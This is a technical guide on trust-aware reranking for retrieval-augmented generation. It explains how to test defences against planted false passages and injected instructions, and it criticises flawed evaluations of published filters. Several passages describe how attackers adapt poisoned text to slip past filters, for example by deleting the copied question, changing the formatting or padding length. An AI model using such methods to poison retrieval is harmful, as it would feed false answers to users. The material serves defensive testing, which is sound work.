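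Systems that reward agreement put minority views at a disadvantage. TriShieldRAG measures agreement by counting shared words, while RA-RAG counts matching answers. When experts disagree, such systems can present the more common view as settled.

Recent corrections are the most dangerous content to lose, because the system may give a wrong answer instead of no answer. Before the city updated its page, the page listed six o'clock and the forum post had the correct time, four. A system that excludes the post still has a trusted, relevant page, so it tells the resident six instead of abstaining. The same happens when a correction appears on a researcher's blog before the journal publishes it. An operator can limit the damage by comparing dates. If a newer low-trust chunk contradicts an older trusted one, the system can mention the conflict in its answer and ask someone to check the page.

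### Choosing between a wrong answer and a missing one

A strict trust policy gives up some correct answers in order to avoid some false ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer costs c. If a low-trust answer is correct with probability p, using it is worth

p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, c is 1 and the system should answer when p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a correct one does good, p has to be above 0.95. If it does a quarter as much, p has to be above 0.2.

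An operator can't use the trust score t in place of p, so they have to estimate p separately for each subject by checking a sample of answers based on low-trust text. The estimate has to account for attacks, which lower p most where someone can profit from a false answer.

Declining to answer is also worth less than 0 if the user urgently needs an answer or will turn to a worse source. The calculation assumes that the system does decline. Karunanidhi's model abstained because its instructions limited it to the retrieved memories, but a model without that limit might answer from its training.

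The studies above don't compare the harm of errors across subjects, so the operator has to judge that. A strict policy is easiest to justify for questions about medicine doses. A wrong dose can injure someone, a pharmacist can usually answer instead, and official guidance covers most common questions, so few answers are lost. Strictness is harder to justify for rare side effects, which patients may report long before any guidance mentions them. The assistant could say that patients have described the effect, without presenting it as established, and advise asking a doctor.

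Strict trust weighting also suits questions about internal policy, for a different reason. The company sets its own rules on leave, so a colleague's forum post about them is weak evidence even when it is right. The operator can restrict such questions to the official documents and lose almost nothing, provided someone keeps those documents current. An employee who gets no answer can ask the personnel department.

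Product advice is different because the most trusted source, the manufacturer, has an interest in the answer. Owners know whether a vacuum cleaner breaks after a year, but a strict policy would leave mostly specifications and advertising. The harm from a poor recommendation is usually a wasted purchase. However, sellers also have the most to gain from planting text here, as the invented products in the Cornell Tech study illustrate. A sensible compromise is to allow a few owners' reports, require more than one independent report before recommending an unfamiliar product, and tell the user that the advice comes from reviews.

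Waiting for trusted sources can make an answer about breaking news useless. If a flood closes Mill Road at noon, residents may post about it an hour before the city updates its page. A resident who drives there needlessly, or stays home because of a false report, loses about half an hour. The assistant should therefore pass on the posts, say when they were written and describe the closure as unconfirmed. But wrongly telling someone that a flooded road is safe to drive on could kill them, so the assistant should wait for an official source before saying it is safe.

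## Testing a trust-aware reranker

A trust-aware reranker can let planted text into the context or exclude legitimate answers, so testers need several measures and several versions of the document collection.

| Step | Main measures | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean collection | Accuracy, false-positive rate, latency | The reranker loses answers or time when nobody is attacking |
| Planted chunks, with each score switched off in turn | Attack success rate, utility retained | One of the scores contributes nothing, or does all the work |
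| Harmless low-trust text added | Places filled by low-trust chunks | The reranker worked only because every low-trust chunk was planted |
| Answers placed in low-trust sources | Share of answer-bearing chunks kept | The reranker shuts out honest answers |
| Mislabelled sources | Attack success rate, share of answer-bearing chunks kept | A single wrong label lets an attack in or removes a good source |
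| Adaptive attacker | Attack success rate with and without the defence | The defence relies on a habit of earlier attackers |
| Paired comparison | Questions gained and lost | The difference could be chance |

Testers need a private copy of the collection and about 200 real questions, as they did when setting the weights. For each question, they record the correct answer and mark every chunk that contains it. They should set the weights and thresholds beforehand, using other questions, because settings tuned on the test questions look better than they are. Kumar and Sahaym split each set of 100 questions into 40 for training, 20 for setting thresholds and 40 for testing. Testers should also record the identifier of every chunk they add, as Karunanidhi did, so they can restore the clean collection exactly between runs.

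### Running the system without an attack

The clean run compares the trust-aware reranker with a plain relevance reranker to show how much performance the operator loses in ordinary use. Testers measure accuracy and the share of answer-containing chunks in the candidate pool that reach the context. If this share drops while accuracy holds steady, the model may be relying on a single remaining chunk or on its training.

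A test has to measure the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, because the rate a filter was designed for can be badly wrong. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented DRS, a filter that detects unusual embeddings and is designed to flag 1% of honest documents. Across four collections, it flagged 10%. Two other filters had no target rate. TrustRAG's clustering step flagged 24% of honest documents, and a contradiction check modelled on ReliabilityRAG flagged 42%.

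Latency depends heavily on hardware. That contradiction check averaged 7.3 seconds per query on a desktop processor, while Shen and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds for theirs on a data-centre GPU. Testers should time the system on the machines it will run on, with a full candidate pool, and report latency for the slowest 5% of queries as well as the median.

The clean run should also count how often the system gives the answer that the attacker will later promote, because these ordinary errors would otherwise count as attack successes. They made up about two percentage points of TriShieldRAG's 13% attack success rate with one planted chunk.

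### Adding planted text and switching off scores

Testers then plant false claims for every question in one run and injected instructions in another. Separate runs are useful because the safety score should mainly stop instructions, while the trust score has to deal with false claims. Testers run the complete reranker first, then repeat the run with relevance, safety and trust switched off one at a time. To switch off a score, they set its weight to zero in a weighted sum or replace the score with 1 in a product. For safety, they also remove its gate.

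If switching off a score changes nothing, the score isn't helping. This was true of the trust weight that Aegis shipped with. It is also a warning sign if one component produces the whole improvement. In the main test by Mohanty and colleagues, TriShieldRAG lowered attack success by 78 percentage points. An early text filter accounted for almost all of that drop by blocking planted text on 99 of 100 questions, so the result gave almost no information about the trust ranking that came after it.

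Utility retained is accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy, and the clean accuracy should be the plain reranker's. Suppose the plain reranker gets 80% right on the clean collection, while a strict trust-aware one gets 60% right there and 54% under attack. Dividing 54 by 60 gives 90%, which looks excellent but leaves out the accuracy lost on the clean collection by adding the defence. Dividing 54 by 80 gives 68%, which includes that loss.

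### Honest text from low-trust sources

Next, testers add harmless low-trust text, such as a few hundred ordinary forum posts, and count how many low-trust chunks reach the context. If the harmless posts disappear along with the planted ones, the reranker is excluding everything from that channel. Some of the added posts should cover the same subjects as the test questions, unlike the harmless untrusted text in Karunanidhi's tests.

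Testers then place the answers in low-trust sources. For half the questions, for example, they can label the chunk with the answer as forum text and remove any trusted copies. A run without planted text shows how many chunks with answers the reranker still keeps. A second run adds planted text to simulate a forum under attack, which the Aegis tests did not cover. In both runs, testers should count wrong answers separately from refusals to answer.

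### Wrong labels

Testers should mislabel sources in both directions. They should give a planted chunk the city's label, as if a comment had inherited its page's trust score, and measure the damage by the attack success rate. They should also give the city's own page a forum label, as an overcautious import might, and measure the loss by the share of answer-bearing chunks the reranker keeps. Testers can also flip a share of all labels, as Li and Chen did with their simulated feedback, and target some errors at the few documents that an answer depends on.

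If trust scores change over time, testers can turn a trusted source hostile and count how many confirmed bad reports it takes to lose its advantage. In a simulation by Kumar and Sahaym, a source with a long good record lost its advantage after 19 bad reports when they assumed that 34% of candidate documents were planted, and after only 3 when they assumed 5%. The 5% assumption also made honest sources lose trust more easily. Their trust fell below neutral once 1.3% of their reports were wrongly bad, compared with 11.5% under the 34% assumption.

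### An attacker who knows the defence

In a test, an adaptive attacker should know the scoring rule, weights, thresholds and trust values, and see which texts reach the context. Kumar and Sahaym gave their attacker up to 500 trial queries for each planted document. Their own learned filter missed 3% of the original attack texts and 98% of the adapted ones.

Testers also have to check that adapted text still works as an attack. An edit can get a passage past a filter but make it match the question so poorly that the retriever never returns it. Kumar and Sahaym therefore count an attack as successful only if the retriever returns the document, the document still makes the false claim, and the filter lets it through.

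### Comparing two versions on the same questions

McNemar's test compares two versions of a reranker on the same questions by counting those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. Comparing only overall accuracy discards this information. For example, testers might run 200 attacked questions with the trust weight off and then on.

| | Right with trust on | Wrong with trust on |
|---|---|---|
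| Right with trust off | 96 | 6 |
| Wrong with trust off | 20 | 78 |

Accuracy rises from 102/200 = 51% to 116/200 = 58%. The trust weight gained 20 questions and lost 6, and the other 174 had the same result both times. If the weight had no real effect, each of the 26 changed questions would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 is

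p = 2 × [C(26,0) + C(26,1) + … + C(26,6)] / 2²⁶ = 0.009

where C(26,k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 26. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Treating the runs as two unrelated samples of 200 questions would give a p-value of about 0.16, and the testers might have dismissed a real improvement.

Karunanidhi used this test on Aegis. The shipped trust weight gained two correct answers overall, with a p-value of 0.80, which is consistent with nine questions gained and seven lost. When the answers came from untrusted sources, the raised weight changed the result on 98 questions, all from correct to incorrect.

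Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the outcome changes on only five questions, p is 0.06 even when all five are gains. If none of 100 attempted attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Mohanty and colleagues found that results on identical inputs differed by 15 points in a pilot with ten questions, but by at most 2.3 points with 100.

Repeated runs show how much the answering model varies, but not how much the result depends on which questions were chosen. Kumar and Sahaym used five random seeds, but the retrieved documents hardly changed between them. They therefore estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions.

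### Trust labels that give away the answer

A test can overstate how well a reranker works if the trust labels reveal which chunks are planted. TriShieldRAG's test had this problem because it gave planted documents a provenance value of 0.1 and honest ones 0.5. Mohanty and colleagues first wrote that the tag didn't help suppress planted text, but later corrected this and called the assumption behind the tag unrealistic. An attacker who posts under an ordinary label would also get 0.5.

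The same problem can arise without such an obvious tag. In the test by Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, every misleading document had one of the three lowest-valued source types. Kumar and Sahaym's perfect separation by source identity also came from sources they had assigned themselves.

If every planted chunk has a lower trust score than every honest one, the test measures only how the system uses perfect labels. Testers can check for this by ranking all the chunks by trust score alone before running the reranker. To fix it, they can give some honest chunks, including some that contain answers, the same trust labels as the planted ones.

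### Planted text that gives itself away

A passage's text can also reveal that it was planted. PoisonedRAG's released code copies the target question into every planted passage, and genuine documents rarely contain a user's question word for word. A filter can therefore get a near-perfect score just by detecting the copied question.

In their October 2026 preprint *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight verifiably used planted text that contained the question. Five had a different cue, such as a fragment repeated up to ten times, or planted passages of 119 to 162 words among honest ones of exactly 100. Two had neither cue, and six weren't described in enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the deployed threshold.

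To measure the effect, they deleted the copied question from PoisonedRAG's passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the passages, compared with 99% before. The table shows how seven filters performed, along with a simple check for whether a document contains the question. Times are averages on a desktop processor without a GPU.

| Filter | Planted text missed, question copied in | Planted text missed, question deleted | Honest text flagged, question deleted | Time per query |
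|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.1% | 487 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% | 7.0% | 15.3% | 125 ms |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% | 19 ms |
| Near-duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.4 ms |
| Contradiction check | 93.5% | 86.6% | 38.8% | 7,258 ms |
| Unusual-wording filter | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 503 ms |
| Kumar and Sahaym's learned filter | 1.5% | 11.8% | 1.4% | 6 ms |
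| Check for the question alone | 0% | 88.2% | 2.3% | not given |

When the planted passages included a copy of the question, the simple check caught all of them and flagged only 2.5% of honest passages. Similar results from a published filter on such passages therefore don't show that it can detect anything besides the copied question. TrustRAG and RAGDefender held up better because they look for groups of similar documents, and five passages making the same false claim resemble each other with or without the question. But that similarity would be absent if an attacker planted only one passage.

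A reranker can also remove most planted passages and still return nothing useful. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released program on the top five passages for each question, where each planted passage contained a copy of the question. The program removed 99% of the planted passages. But planted passages had filled all five places for 86 of the 100 questions, and the program returned an empty context for 84.

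Before running any defence, testers can measure what share of their planted texts contain the question word for word, and what share have a length between the 5th and 95th percentiles for honest text. In Kumar and Sahaym's medical collection, these shares were 100% and 0%, so a filter could have found every planted text using either the copied question or the length.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

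Detection studies often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen planted chunk gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. RAGuard combines a chunk's similarity to the query with how predictable its wording is. Its AUROC was 0.953 on the original PoisonedRAG passages and 0.758 after the copied question was removed from them.

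AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the threshold is useless. Suppose four honest chunks have suspicion scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, and two planted ones have 0.04 and 0.30. The planted chunk scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so AUROC is 7/8 = 0.875. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 misses both planted chunks. A threshold of 0.035 would catch both but also flag one honest chunk.

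Kumar and Sahaym found an extreme case in their own learned filter. On the medical collection, the filter initially had an AUROC of 1.000 and missed no planted texts at its deployed threshold. After they padded the planted texts to a normal length with shuffled words from honest passages, AUROC fell only to 0.953, but the miss rate at that threshold rose to 98.6%, and the share of planted text reaching the context rose from 0 to 94%. A threshold set to flag 5% of honest documents would have lowered the miss rate to 32%, so recalibration could have recovered much of the loss.

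The filter had learned to treat short documents as planted. Without length as an input, it missed only about 3% of the padded texts, and a different kind of model given all the original inputs, including length, missed none. The collapse was therefore a fault of this filter that others may not share. AUROC alone would not have revealed it.

The test padded text with shuffled words because real sentences would have changed the content as well as the length. An earlier draft emphasized that the unusual-wording filter failed on text padded with real sentences. That claim was withdrawn because the filter caught everything again when the padding was shuffled.

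A reranker that demotes chunks has the same problem, because a weighted sum depends on the size of each score. In the small example, a planted chunk with a suspicion score of 0.04 is only 0.03 less safe than the least suspicious honest chunk. With a relevance weight of 0.6 and a safety weight of 0.2, that adds only 0.2 × 0.03/0.6 = 0.01 to the margin.

The study is small, with each result based on 40 questions per collection and 21,000 to 34,000 documents in each collection. Kumar and Sahaym used one retriever and no reranker, and they generated the planted text for three of the four collections from published templates. They tested only their own re-implementations of RAGuard and most of the other filters, and a mistake in an earlier version made DRS appear to block most honest documents. Their two measures of planted text predicted the wrong direction in 40 of 90 individual comparisons,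 although they did indicate which collections would produce near-perfect scores. The preprint is not peer reviewed, and a conference rejected an earlier version. The deleted-question result is the most convincing because the test changes only one thing in text that the attack's creators wrote.

### Attackers who do not adapt

TriShieldRAG shows how much a test result can depend on the way an attacker formats the poisoned passages. Its early text filter gives a document 0.5 for containing the target question and blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. All 500 PoisonedRAG passages for Natural Questions scored exactly 0.5, so the filter blocked them all. Mohanty and colleagues changed only the formatting, leaving out the copied question and using an ordinary title. The scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.31, and the filter blocked none of the passages. The table shows attack success rates for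 the whole system.

| Collection and attacker | No defence | TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, original attack | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions, changed formatting | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, original attack | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA, changed formatting | 86% | 85% |

On Natural Questions, the new formatting reduced the attack's success against the undefended system from 79% to 56%. With TriShieldRAG, the reformatted attack succeeded 62% of the time, six points more than with no defence. Comparing that 62% with the original 79% would wrongly suggest that TriShieldRAG still helped. On HotpotQA, the defence made no measurable difference. It failed even though the planted documents still carried the tag that lowered their provenance value, which in effect identified them as planted.

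The defence made matters worse on Natural Questions, and the reason is unclear. Mohanty and colleagues attribute the decline to the final step, which discards the least trusted documents when the answering models disagree. But in their controlled test, that step discarded a genuine document on at most one question in 100 once two or more of the five chunks were planted. The panel of models may have contributed, since on several questions Claude answered correctly or pointed out the contradiction but was outvoted by two smaller models.

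This attacker did no optimisation and never queried the system, so 62% is not a worst case. Kumar and Sahaym's adapted texts raised RAGuard's miss rate from 16% to 90%, even though the attacker had practised only on their own filter. TrustRAG missed 7% of the adapted texts, but it flagged 49% of legitimate documents.

### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer with little time should start with the first three questions, because a bad answer to any of them can make a high detection rate meaningless.

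- Do honest chunks, including some that contain answers, have the same trust labels as planted ones?
- How often does the planted text contain the question word for word, and is it of ordinary length?
- Did the attacker know the defence, and did the testers run the same attack without it?
- What are the miss rate and false-positive rate at the threshold in use?
- How much accuracy does the reranker lose on the clean collection, compared with a plain relevance reranker?
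- What happens when testers switch off each score or mislabel a source?
- How many questions did the defence gain and lose, and could chance explain the difference?
- How long do the slowest queries take on the operator's own hardware?
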